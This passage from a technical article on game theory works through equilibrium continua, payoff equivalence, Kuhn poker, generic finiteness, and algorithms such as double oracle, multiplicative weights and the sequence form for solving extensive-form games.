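**Player 1 always chooses L.** Player 2 then chooses a, because 3 is more than 0, and player 1 gets 11. Play never reaches the choice between c and d, so player 2 is indifferent there. Switching to R and S would give player 1 12(1 − q), which is at most 11 only if q ≥ 1/12. Switching to R and T would give at most 6. Every q from 1/12 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium, with payoffs (11, 3).

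**Player 1 never chooses L.** If player 1 always chose S after R, player 2 would choose c, and T would give player 1 6 instead of 0. If player 1 always chose T, player 2 would choose d, and S would give player 1 12 instead of 0. So player 1 must mix S and T, which requires 12(1 − q) = 6q, or q = 2/3. Player 2 must be indifferent between c and d, which requires 2x_S = x_T, so x_S = 1/3 and x_T = 2/3. Player 2 strictly prefers b. Player 1 gets 4, which is more than the 3 from L, and player 2 gets 5/3 + 2/3 = 7/3.

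**Player 1 sometimes chooses L.** By the same argument as before, player 1 must also use both S and T. All three plans must be equally good, so q = 2/3 and 3 + 8p = 4, which gives p = 1/8. Player 2 must be indifferent at both information sets, so 3x_L = 5x_S and 2x_S = x_T. The solution is x_L = 5/14, x_S = 3/14 and x_T = 3/7, with payoffs (4, 3/2).

### The hidden family at (4, 3/2)

Hou lists the equilibria that pay (11, 3) as a continuum but gives only one mixed strategy profile for (4, 3/2). In fact, this profile belongs to a continuum too. The conditions on player 2 fix only p = 1/8 and q = 2/3, while a mixed strategy over four plans has three free numbers. Let s be the probability of the plan "a and c":

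| Plan | Probability | s = 0 | s = 1/12 | s = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | s | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| a and d | 1/8 − s | 1/8 | 1/24 | 0 |
| b and c | 2/3 − s | 2/3 | 7/12 | 13/24 |
| b and d | 5/24 + s | 5/24 | 7/24 | 1/3 |

Every s from 0 to 1/8 gives valid probabilities and an equilibrium with the same payoffs. Hou's profile has s = 1/12, where the choices at the two information sets are independent because 1/8 · 2/3 = 1/12.

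The payoff table also shows why s does not matter. In every column, and for both players, the entries for "a and c" and "b and d" have the same sum as those for "a and d" and "b and c". Moving probability in equal amounts from the second pair of plans to the first therefore leaves all expected payoffs unchanged.

The continuum at (11, 3) has a different cause. There p = 1, so player 2 has nothing to correlate, and the free number is q itself. The next table gives the dimension of each set of equilibria, where 0 means a single point:

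| Payoffs | Full normal form | Reduced normal form | Behavioural strategies | Realisation plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 3) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (4, 7/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 3/2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The full normal form has an extra dimension at (11, 3) and (4, 3/2) because it splits L into "L and S" and "L and T". Behavioural strategies have an extra dimension only at (11, 3), where player 1 never chooses R and can plan any mixture of S and T. No description reduces the (11, 3) equilibria to a single point, because player 2's choice of q makes R unattractive to player 1.

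A stricter equilibrium concept can remove the free choices. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) requires every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given beliefs about how play got there. Suppose player 1 plans L but has to choose between S and T after an unexpected R. If q < 2/3, player 1 should choose S, but then player 2 should always choose c, which contradicts q < 2/3. If q > 2/3, player 1 should choose T, but then player 2 should always choose d, which contradicts q > 2/3. This leaves only q = 2/3, with player 1 planning S with probability 1/3, which is a single point of the two-dimensional set. The other two equilibria reach every information set, so they also meet the requirement, and all three outcomes remain.

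### Are the equilibria all payoff-equivalent?

Cao and Dang object to the normal form partly because it can have a vast number of equilibria, "all of which are payoff equivalent". They also call these equilibria behaviourally equivalent. Both descriptions are correct for equilibria with the same realisation plans, such as those with different values of s above.

The claim is false for the game as a whole. Player 1 gets 11 in some equilibria and 4 in others, and in those where player 1 gets 4, player 2 gets either 7/3 or 3/2. Finding only one equilibrium is therefore not enough to establish what the players can expect from the game.

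Strategies can also be payoff-equivalent without being realisation-equivalent. Player 2's strategies with q = 1/12 and q = 1 lead to different play if player 1 chooses R, so they are not realisation-equivalent. But in equilibrium player 1 chooses L, and both strategies lead to the same ending.

Cao and Dang also point out that, conversely, one equilibrium of the normal form, or one pair of realisation plans, can correspond to infinitely many equilibria in behavioural strategies. The (11, 3) equilibria are an example. For any fixed q, the reduced normal form has a single equilibrium in which player 1 plays L, but in behavioural strategies player 1 can plan S with any probability. Replacing mixed strategies with behavioural ones removes the multiplicity caused by correlation but can bring back choices that the reduced normal form leaves out.

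### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, all equilibria have the same payoffs. Let v be player 1's payoff in the equilibrium (x, y) and v′ the payoff in the equilibrium (x′, y′), and suppose player 1 plays x′ against y. Player 1 then gets at most v, because x is a best response to y, and at least v′, because y′ is a best response to x′. So v is at least v′. Exchanging the two equilibria shows that v′ is also at least v, so the two payoffs are equal.

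The same argument shows that x′ and y also form an equilibrium, so players can combine strategies from different equilibria. In the game with moves L and R, such a combination need not be an equilibrium. If player 1 takes L from the (11, 3) equilibria and player 2 takes b with q = 2/3 from the (4, 7/3) equilibrium, player 1 gets 3 and would gain by switching to R.

Von Stengel derives both properties from linear programming. Each player's equilibrium strategies are the optimal solutions of a linear program, and the two programs have the same optimal value. The set of a player's equilibrium mixed strategies is therefore convex, and any strategy in it is enough to determine the value of the game.

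Equal payoffs do not imply equal outcomes. In Kuhn's poker, player 1 can choose any number t from 0 to 1/3 and play as follows:

- With a Jack, bet with probability t, and otherwise check and fold to a bet.
- With a Queen, check, and call a bet with probability t + 1/3.
- With a King, bet with probability 3t, and otherwise check and call a bet.

Each of these strategies is optimal and loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand against player 2's equilibrium strategy. But the probability that player 1 bets is 4t/3, which ranges from 0 to 4/9 across these strategies.

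In behavioural strategies, these equilibria form a one-dimensional family. The reduced normal form also lets a player correlate the choices made with different cards. For t strictly between 0 and 1/3, player 1 uses two options with each card, which gives eight plans. The probabilities of these plans have seven degrees of freedom, and the behavioural strategy removes three, so each t gives a four-dimensional family. Varying t adds one dimension and player 2's one free number adds another, so the full set of equilibria has dimension 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

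### Generic payoffs and finitely many outcomes

Kuhn's poker can have infinitely many equilibrium outcomes because its payoffs are special. Its 30 endings use only four amounts, a win or loss of $1 or $2. Kreps and Wilson proved that an extensive-form game with perfect recall and generic payoffs has finitely many equilibrium outcomes. *Direct Proofs of Generic Finiteness of Nash Equilibrium Outcomes* (Govindan and Wilson, 2001) later gave a short proof using elementary tools and a similar result for the normal form.

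Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, call payoffs generic if the vector of every player's payoff at every ending lies outside a certain exceptional set. This set is defined by polynomial equations and inequalities and has a lower dimension than the space of all payoffs. Payoffs drawn independently from continuous distributions fall outside such a set with probability 1. In a zero-sum game, however, player 2's payoffs are the negatives of player 1's. Zero-sum payoffs therefore form a lower-dimensional set themselves, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

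Counting equations and unknowns shows why the number of equilibrium outcomes is usually finite. Suppose we know which moves the players use with positive probability at the information sets that play reaches. A player who mixes m moves at one of these sets adds m − 1 unknown probabilities and must be indifferent between the m moves, which adds m − 1 equations. With generic payoffs, these equations are independent enough to leave only isolated solutions, and a system of polynomial equations and inequalities can have only finitely many of those. Probabilities at unreached information sets do not appear in the equations and may remain free, but they do not affect the outcome.

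For the equilibrium with payoffs (4, 3/2), there are four unknowns and four equations. In Kuhn's poker, player 1 mixes at three information sets and player 2 at two, so there are five unknowns and five equations. However, player 1's three indifference conditions have to determine player 2's two probabilities. If b is the probability that player 2 bets a Jack after a check and c the probability that player 2 calls with a Queen, the conditions are c = 1/3, b = 1/3 and b = c. Player 2's two conditions have to determine player 1's three probabilities, which leaves t free. Almost any small change to the payoffs at the endings would make player 1's three conditions inconsistent, which would eliminate this family of equilibria.

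By contrast, the continuum at (11, 3) survives such changes. If player 1's payoff of 24 becomes 24.2, the condition on q becomes 12.1(1 − q) ≤ 11, so q can range from 1/11 to 1 instead of from 1/12 to 1. There are still infinitely many equilibria with the same outcome. Von Stengel and colleagues found the same pattern in games with random payoffs, with about 99 equilibria but only 22 outcomes per game on the largest trees.

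Finiteness also helps theorists define a solution. In the 2025 paper, Govindan and Wilson let a solution be a connected set of equilibria instead of a single one. The outcome changes continuously along such a set, but with generic payoffs it can take only finitely many values, so every equilibrium in the set has the same outcome. The equilibria differ only in what players would do off the path of play.

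The theorem requires the payoff at each ending to vary independently. Many models instead assign payoffs to a shorter list of results, such as who wins an auction and at what price, and several endings can share a result. Economists call such a model a game form, and finiteness can fail for it. Govindan and McLennan (2001), in *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms*, found a counterexample with more than two players. *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Bimatrix Game Forms* (2008) gives one with two players, in which a continuum of equilibrium probability distributions over the results exists for an open set of payoffs, so a small enough change in the payoffs does not remove it.

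### Degeneracy

Von Stengel calls a two-player table degenerate if some mixed strategy gives positive probability to fewer pure strategies than it has pure best responses. In the game with moves L and R, L uses one plan but has two best responses, "a and c" and "a and d". Player 1's mixture at (4, 3/2) uses three plans, and all four of player 2's plans are best responses to it.

A table whose entries are independent random numbers is nondegenerate with probability 1, so it has a finite, odd number of equilibria. The normal form of a tree is often degenerate even with generic payoffs, because one ending can fill several cells. In the example, the payoffs (11, 3) appear twice in the column for L. Changing only one of these cells removes the continuum. If player 2 gets 3.1 instead of 3 in the cell for L and "a and d", the segment of equilibria shrinks to one equilibrium near its end at q = 1/12.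 In this equilibrium, player 1 chooses L with probability 20/21 and "R and S" with probability 1/21. But the new table is not the normal form of this tree, since both cells describe the same ending.

Degeneracy causes trouble for pivoting methods, such as the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player tables. These methods keep a list of variables that are allowed to be positive. Each step adds one variable to the list and increases it until another variable on the list falls to zero and is removed. In a degenerate game, two variables can reach zero at the same moment, making it ambiguous which to remove. A method that breaks such ties carelessly can return to an earlier list and cycle forever.

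The usual remedy is the lexicographic rule. It has the same effect as adding tiny amounts ε, ε², ε³ and so on to the constants in the equations, so that no two variables can reach zero together. The program leaves the constants unchanged and breaks a tie by comparing further columns of its table, one at a time, until it finds a difference. Von Stengel and colleagues found that it often had to compare many columns, and sometimes all the relevant ones. They therefore used exact arithmetic, because rounding errors can hide a tie or create a false one.

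Their method meets such a tie at the last step on the example game. If the program stops as soon as it can, it finds the equilibrium with L, a and q = 1, but if it follows the lexicographic rule strictly, it takes extra steps and finds the one with q = 1/12 instead. These are the two ends of the segment at (11, 3), so the tie-breaking rule changes the equilibrium but not the outcome.

Listing all equilibria is harder too, because a finite list cannot contain every point of a continuum. Von Stengel describes a solution for two-player tables. The set of equilibria is a union of finitely many convex pieces, so it is enough to list the corners of each piece and record which corners belong together. The number of corners depends on the description:

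| Payoffs | Full normal form | Reduced normal form | Realisation plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 3) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 7/3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3/2) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

A list of corners can omit the equilibrium that is easiest to interpret. At (4, 3/2), the corners listed for the reduced normal form are s = 0 and s = 1/8, and both correlate player 2's choices. The choices are independent at s = 1/12, which lies between them. To recover p = 1/8 and q = 2/3, one has to convert either corner to behavioural form.

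## Solving the normal form without writing it out

The size of the normal form is an obstacle only for methods that must process the whole table. Some methods generate plans one at a time, as needed, and one method handles all the plans at once through a short formula.

### The linear program for a zero-sum table

In a zero-sum game, let A be the table of player 1's payoffs, with a row for each of player 1's plans and a column for each of player 2's. If player 2 uses the mixed strategy y, plan i gives player 1 an expected payoff of (Ay)ᵢ. Player 2 wants the largest of these payoffs to be as small as possible, which is a linear program:

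minimise u, subject to u ≥ (Ay)ᵢ for every plan i of player 1,

where the entries of y are non-negative and sum to 1. Player 1's program is the mirror image: maximise v, subject to v ≤ (xᵀA)ⱼ for every plan j of player 2. Any solutions that satisfy the constraints have v ≤ xᵀAy ≤ u, and by the duality theorem of linear programming the largest v equals the smallest u. This number is the value of the game.

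A small game tree from von Stengel, with its moves renamed, gives a table of six cells. Player 1 either stays out, for a payoff of 3, or goes in. If player 1 goes in, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 then goes up or down without seeing that choice.

| Player 1's plan | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| out | 3 | 3 |
| in and up | 0 | 6 |
| in and down | 2 | 5 |

If player 2 chooses right with probability q, the program finds the smallest u that is at least 3, 6q and 2 + 3q. The minimum is u = 3, reached at any q up to 1/3. Player 1's program gives v = 3, with "out" as the only optimal plan.

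For Kuhn's three-card poker, player 2's program is easy to solve, with 65 unknowns (64 probabilities and u) and 27 inequalities. With 13 cards, it has about 67 million unknowns and 1.6 million inequalities, and the table A has about 107 trillion entries. The textbook simplex method moves from one candidate solution to the next by pivoting, and a pivot can change every entry of its table. At a billion entries per second, one such pivot would take about 30 hours.

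### Wilson's method

Most plans have probability zero in any solution that a pivoting method visits. The economist Robert Wilson used this fact in his 1972 paper *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form*. His method runs the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which also works for games that are not zero-sum, but stores only the plans that the players currently use.

A pivot has to stop when a plan in use falls to probability zero, or when a plan that the other player does not use becomes as good as the ones they do use. The first condition is easy to check, but the second is difficult because there can be exponentially many unused plans.

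As von Stengel explains, Wilson first ignores the unused plans and takes the longest step that the stored ones allow. Backward induction on the tree then finds the other player's best response at the new point. If it beats the plans in use, the step was too long, so Wilson adds that plan as a constraint and computes a shorter step. He repeats this until no plan does better than those in use.

In the small game above, suppose player 1 uses "out" and the algorithm raises q from 0:

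| Constraints so far | Largest q allowed | Player 1's best response there | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| q ≤ 1 | 1 | in and up | 6 |
| also 6q ≤ 3 | 1/2 | in and down | 3.5 |
| also 2 + 3q ≤ 3 | 1/3 | out, tied with in and down | 3 |

The correct step ends at q = 1/3. Here the method had to look at every plan, but in a large game it may need only a tiny fraction of them.

Wilson's method is not guaranteed to be fast. The Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many pivots on some specially constructed games, even zero-sum ones, although von Stengel writes that this does not seem typical. Wilson's description also gives no upper limit on how many plans the method has to store.

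### Checking exponentially many constraints on demand

In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo found a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum game trees with perfect recall. Von Stengel describes it as the first, apart from an overlooked 1962 result by I. V. Romanovskii.

Koller and Megiddo treat the players differently. Player 1's unknowns are realisation weights, which satisfy a short list of linear equations. Player 2 still has whole plans, each of which gives one constraint:

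maximise v, subject to v ≤ (player 1's expected payoff against plan t) for every plan t of player 2.

For 13-card Kuhn poker this program has 54 unknowns, namely 53 realisation weights and v, but still about 67 million constraints.

The ellipsoid method can solve such a program without listing the constraints. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, that constraint rules out at least half the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. If the centre satisfies every constraint, the method cuts away the points with a lower v. The number of steps depends on the number of unknowns and the number of digits in the data, but not on the number of constraints.

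The method needs to find a violated constraint quickly, which backward induction can do. Given player 1's weights, it finds the plan of player 2 that gives player 1 the lowest payoff. If that payoff is at least the proposed v, the constraints for all of player 2's plans hold. Otherwise, the constraint for this plan is violated. This search takes time linear in the size of the tree. Updating the ellipsoid takes longer, but still only polynomial time in the number of unknowns, so the whole algorithm takes polynomial time.

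### How many plans a mixed strategy needs

Koller and Megiddo (1996) then addressed the storage problem in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games*. They proved that every mixed strategy has a realisation-equivalent one that uses no more plans than the tree has nodes.

For a player with perfect recall, a simple procedure converts realisation weights into a mixed strategy. Each round selects a plan whose sequences all have positive weight, assigns it the largest probability those weights allow, and subtracts that probability from each of them. At least one weight falls to zero and the remaining weights stay consistent, so the step can be repeated. The weights are used up after at most as many rounds as the player has sequences, so the mixed strategy uses at most that many plans.

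In the equilibrium with payoffs (4, 3/2) from the game with three equilibrium outcomes, player 2 chooses a with probability 1/8 and b with 7/8 at one information set, and c with 2/3 and d with 1/3 at the other. The procedure can run as follows:

| Plan | Probability | Left for a | Left for b | Left for c | Left for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and c | 2/3 | 1/8 | 5/24 | 0 | 1/3 |
| b and d | 5/24 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
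| a and d | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the mixed strategy with s = 0 in the hidden family of equilibria, and it uses three plans instead of four.

A tighter bound is d + 1 plans, where d is the number of free probabilities in a player's behavioural strategy. If a mixed strategy uses more than d + 1 plans, we can shift probability between them without changing any realisation weight until one plan drops out. In 13-card Kuhn poker, each player has d = 26 and so needs at most 27 plans, although player 2 has 67 million to choose from.

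Koller and Megiddo used this bound to keep the number of stored plans small in Wilson's method. But the bound does not determine which 27 plans an equilibrium uses, and searching all sets of that size would be infeasible.

### Double oracle

The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, looks for the right plans by trial. It starts with one or a few plans for each player and repeats three steps:

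1. Solve the small table formed by the plans found so far.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's solution, among all plans in the full game.
3. Add these plans to the table. If neither improves on the solution, stop.

In the game with "out", "up" and "down", suppose the table starts with the plans "in and up" and "right". Player 2's best response is "left", which enters the table. When player 2 plays "left", player 1's best response is "out", which also enters. The small game now has many equilibria, in which player 1 plays "out" and q is anything from 0 to 1/2. If the solver returns q = 0, no plan does better and the algorithm stops without generating "in and down". If it returns q = 1/2, "in and down" gives 3.5 and enters the table. The running time therefore depends on which equilibrium the solver returns.

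In practice, the algorithm often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. In the worst case it can be very slow, as Zhang and Sandholm (2024) show in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. In one of their games, chance picks one of k boards, both players see it, and each chooses 0 or 1 at the same time. On board 1, player 2 wins if the choices differ. On any other board, player 2 wins only if player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. The game has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two plans.

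Suppose player 1 starts with "1 everywhere" and player 2 with "0 everywhere". Player 1's best response is to copy player 2's plan, which wins on every board. Against "1 everywhere", player 2 can win only on board 1, by choosing 0 there, and player 2's choices on the other boards make no difference. An unlucky tie-break therefore gives player 2 a new plan that none of player 1's stored copies beats on every board. Player 2 can go through these plans in binary counting order, which takes at least 2^(k − 1) rounds. With 20 boards, the tree has 80 endings, but the algorithm can take 524,288 rounds, and until then player 1 could gain 0.1 by deviating.

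This example requires every choice the algorithm leaves open to go badly. Zhang and Sandholm point out that the example fails if the algorithm adds a best response only when it improves the payoff by some minimum amount. They also construct games with exponential running times and no ties, but these games have a compact description that is not a tree. It is not known whether double oracle can take exponentially many rounds on a tree without unlucky tie-breaking.

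Some variants add individual moves to a restricted tree, so that players can combine moves from different plans. According to *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023), this limits the number of restricted games to at most the number of information sets. The total work can still be exponential. For example, one such variant, extensive-form double oracle, halves its error tolerance for each new restricted game, which roughly quadruples the number of learning steps each time.

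Recent work has improved double oracle without removing the worst case. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) adds exploration to the search for new plans. For certain games, it gives a bound on the expected number of rounds that approaches 2 + 2S with enough exploration, where S measures how many plans the equilibrium uses. It gives no such bound for games in general.

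*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) starts from a version that solves the small table only approximately, using a rule called multiplicative weights. The players choose plans with probability proportional to their weights, and after every round the algorithm multiplies each plan's weight by the exponential of η times the plan's payoff, where η is a learning rate. An earlier algorithm reset all the weights to be equal whenever a new plan arrived. *Virtual Double Oracle* instead gives the new plan the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This takes little computation, because a plan's total past payoff is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. If two old plans have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets weight 3, their probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, while a reset would give each plan 1/3.

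With k plans after T rounds, the error bound improves from order √(k ln k / T) to order √(k/T). This assumes that the total penalty for inserting plans grows at most linearly with k, which Wang and colleagues support with measurements but do not prove in general. The improved bound covers only deviations to plans that the algorithm has already found, and k can be large.

### Learning over all the plans at once

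Multiplicative weights can also run on every plan from the beginning, even with 67 million plans. *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* gives a way to do this exactly, with each round taking time linear in the number of the player's sequences.

**The weights factorise.** Against fixed opponents, a plan's payoff is a sum of contributions from the sequences it prescribes. Let G(σ) be the total contribution of the sequence σ over all past rounds. The plan's weight is the exponential of η times the sum of its G(σ), and the exponential of a sum is a product:

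weight of a plan = ∏ b(σ), over the sequences σ it prescribes, with b(σ) = exp(η · G(σ)).

One number per sequence therefore determines the weights of all the plans.

**The kernel adds them up.** To turn weights into probabilities, the algorithm needs their total, which is a sum over exponentially many plans:

W = Σ ∏ b(σ), where the sum runs over plans and the product over each plan's sequences.

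This is a special case of what the paper calls the kernel, which in general takes two lists of numbers instead of one.

**The counting recursion evaluates it.** The recursion that counts reduced plans also computes W if each move's term is multiplied by its b(σ). At an information set J that comes after the sequence σ,

W_J = Σ b(σa) · ∏ W_J′,

where the sum runs over the moves a at J and the product over the information sets J′ that come next after σa. For player 2 in 13-card Kuhn poker, this gives a product of 26 brackets with two terms each. Multiplying out the brackets would produce 67 million terms, but evaluating them takes 26 additions and 25 multiplications.

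Setting b(σ) to zero and computing W again gives the total weight of the plans that avoid σ. The realisation weight of σ is one minus the ratio of this total to the original W. Repeating this for every sequence would take quadratic time, but two passes are enough because the behavioural probability of a move at J is that move's term in W_J divided by W_J. The first pass runs from the last information sets to the root and computes every W_J, and the second runs back and computes the strategy.

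In the stop-or-continue game with payoffs 1, 2 and 0, set η = ln 2, so that each unit of payoff doubles a plan's weight:

| Rounds | Stop | Continue, good | Continue, bad | Probability of continuing | Probability of good | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5/7 | 4/5 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 17/21 | 16/17 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 1.97 |

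After one round, for example, the second information set has W = 4 + 1 = 5 and the first has W = 2 + 5 = 7, so the player continues with probability 5/7 and then chooses "good" with probability 4/5. Unlike steepest ascent in the behavioural probabilities, this rule cannot get stuck at "always stop", because the weight of "continue, good" is always positive and grows relative to the weights of the other plans in every round.

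The number of rounds also stays manageable. A player's average regret is how much more per round they would have earned with the best fixed plan. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the standard guarantee for N plans and T rounds is an average regret of at most √(2 ln N / T). Going from 3 to 13 cards raises player 2's number of plans from 64 to more than 67 million, but the rounds needed to guarantee an average regret of 0.01 rise only from about 83,000 to about 360,000. In a zero-sum game, if both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

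An optimistic version of the rule, which uses the last round's payoffs to predict the next round's, converges faster. In tests on three- and four-player poker games, its regret levelled off, while regret kept growing for two versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, a popular method that learns separately at each information set. However, the optimistic version diverged in one game at the largest learning rate. The strongest convergence guarantee also requires the normal form to have a unique equilibrium. Correlations between information sets can create extra equilibria in the normal form even if the equilibrium in realisation plans is unique.

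Solving a game therefore need not take exponential time, even when its normal form is exponentially large. With the recursion, each round takes little computation, and the number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of the number of plans. But this relies on the weights factorising over sequences, which not all distributions over plans do.

### When complete plans matter

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a strategy for every player from a known joint distribution and tells each player only their own. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree, the mediator recommends a complete plan to each player before play begins. The equilibrium conditions are linear in the probabilities of combinations of plans. A linear program can therefore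 find such an equilibrium, but only in time polynomial in the size of the normal-form table.

Realisation weights are not enough here. Suppose player 1 hides a coin in one hand. Chance then shows player 2 heads or tails, and player 2 guesses the hand, winning $1 from player 1 if right and paying $1 if wrong. A plan for player 2 is a pair of guesses, one for heads and one for tails. Compare two mediators:

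- The independent mediator chooses the hand and both guesses with three separate fair coin tosses.
- The linked mediator tosses coins only for the two guesses. It tells player 1 to use the left hand if the guesses are the same and the right hand if they differ.

Under both mediators, each of the eight endings has probability 1/8, because either guess on its own is independent of the hand. With the independent mediator, neither player can gain by disobeying, so its distribution is an equilibrium. The linked mediator's distribution is not an equilibrium, because the two recommended guesses together reveal where the coin is, even though player 2 will make only one of them. A player 2 who hears "right after heads, right after tails" knows that the coin is in the left hand and will guess left.

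Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed a different concept in 2008, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which players hear a recommended move only when they reach the information set where they need it. The linked mediator then reveals no extra information, and its distribution is an equilibrium. They showed that in two-player trees with perfect recall and no chance moves, a polynomial number of linear constraints describes all these equilibria. Unless P = NP, no such description exists for normal-form correlated equilibria, or for extensive-form ones once there are chance moves. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) notes that even with chance moves, one can find a single extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, either directly or by learning.

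For complete plans, finding a good equilibrium is harder than finding any equilibrium. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) report in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether some normal-form correlated equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given threshold. So no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, whether or not P = NP.

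Finding an arbitrary equilibrium through learning is not easy either. Players need low swap regret to reach a normal-form correlated equilibrium. Swap regret measures how much they could have gained by following a rule such as "whenever I used plan s, use plan s′ instead", whereas ordinary regret compares their play only with a single fixed plan. The standard algorithm for swap regret runs a separate learner for every plan, so making one learner fast is not enough.

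*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) led to a better bound, under which players in a tree with m nodes can reduce their average swap regret to ε in about m to the power 1/ε rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in m for a fixed ε but grows very quickly as ε shrinks. With m = 100 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10²⁰ rounds, compared with 10,000 (m/ε²) for ordinary regret. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee an average swap regret of ε in a number of rounds polynomial in both m and 1/ε. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this result by showing that, if the strategy set has dimension d, guaranteeing a swap regret that is only polynomially small in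 d can take exponentially many rounds.

These lower bounds apply to learning against an adversary, so a different kind of algorithm could still be fast. In November 2026 Cheval and colleagues showed that finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium of a tree with perfect recall belongs to PPAD. The hardest problems in this class of search problems include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table. With two players, membership in PPAD follows from known results, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. With three or more players, a Nash equilibrium may require irrational probabilities, so a program can only approximate it.

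Their proof starts from such an approximation and uses Koller and Megiddo's theorem to write each player's strategy with at most d + 1 plans. With ten players and d = 6 for each, this still leaves 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) combinations of plans. The next step reduces them to at most 1 + 10 · 6 · 7 = 421 combinations without changing what any player could gain by disobeying. A linear program then finds exact probabilities for these combinations.

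Cheval and colleagues also prove that the problem is PPAD-complete, even for two players, if the equilibrium may use only a limited number of combinations, roughly quadratic in the size of the tree. Without such a limit, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm or proved that the problem is PPAD-hard.

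## The sequence form: linear payoffs at the size of the tree

The normal form makes payoffs linear by giving every complete plan its own probability. The sequence form also makes them linear, by treating each product of a player's move probabilities as a single variable. A player has at most as many of these products as the tree has nodes, so the sequence form stays about as small as the tree.

### One variable for each product

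In the stop-or-continue game with payoffs 1, 2 and 0, set r = x and s = xy. Then r is the weight of continuing, and s is the weight of continuing and then choosing good. The expected payoff 1 − x + 2xy becomes

u = 1 − r + 2s, with 0 ≤ s ≤ r ≤ 1.

These inequalities describe a triangle whose corners are the three reduced plans: "stop" at (0, 0), "continue, bad" at (1, 0) and "continue, good" at (1, 1). The payoff is linear, so it has its maximum at a corner, here (1, 1).

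The earlier difficulties disappear in these variables:

- The behavioural strategies (0, 0) and (1, 1/2) both have a payoff of 1, but their midpoint has 3/4. In the triangle they become the points (0, 0) and (1, 1/2), whose midpoint (1/2, 1/4) has a payoff of 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same as a coin toss between the two strategies.
- A player who always stops is at the corner (0, 0), whatever they plan to do next. From there the payoff rises at once along the edge to (1, 1), so the corner is not a local maximum.
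- With payoffs 1, 1 and 0, the payoff is 1 − r + s. The best responses are the points with s = r, so the L-shaped set becomes a line segment, which is convex.

### The constraints and the theorem

For each information set I, let σ_I be the one sequence of the player's own moves that leads to it. A player's realisation plan r gives a weight to every sequence and satisfies

- r(∅) = 1
- Σ r(σ_I a) = r(σ_I) for every information set I, summed over the moves a at I
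- r(σ) ≥ 0 for every sequence σ.

The second condition means that the moves at an information set share out the weight of arriving there.

Conversely, any list of numbers that satisfies these conditions is the realisation plan of some mixed strategy. The ratio rule turns the list into a behavioural strategy with these weights, and by Kuhn's theorem, this has an equivalent mixed strategy. The weights of every pure strategy satisfy the conditions. The weights of a mixed strategy do too, because they are an average of pure strategies' weights, and averaging preserves linear equations and inequalities.

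By a companion theorem, two strategies are realisation-equivalent if and only if they have the same realisation plan. The sequence form therefore keeps everything about a strategy that affects the outcome and drops the correlations between information sets.

Farina builds the set of realisation plans backwards from the end of the tree. Where the player waits for a signal, the set is the product of the sets that follow each signal. Where the player moves, it is the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing them) of the sets that follow each move. In Kuhn's three-card poker, player 1's set is a product of three triangles like the one above, one per card, and player 2's set is a six-dimensional cube.

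The sequence form can be so small because it needs only the inequalities that define the flat faces of player 2's cube, while the normal form lists the cube's corners. With 13 cards, the cube has 26 dimensions and 52 faces, but about 67 million corners, one for each pure strategy.

Several people found this description independently. According to Bernhard von Stengel, I. V. Romanovskii published an equivalent construction in 1962, but English-speaking researchers long overlooked it. Reinhard Selten used the same strategy sets in 1988 for their linearity, but not for computation. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo stated the constraints in 1992, but their ellipsoid algorithm applied them to only one of the two players. In 1996 von Stengel described the sequence form in detail, with realisation plans for both players.

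### Matrices for a two-person game

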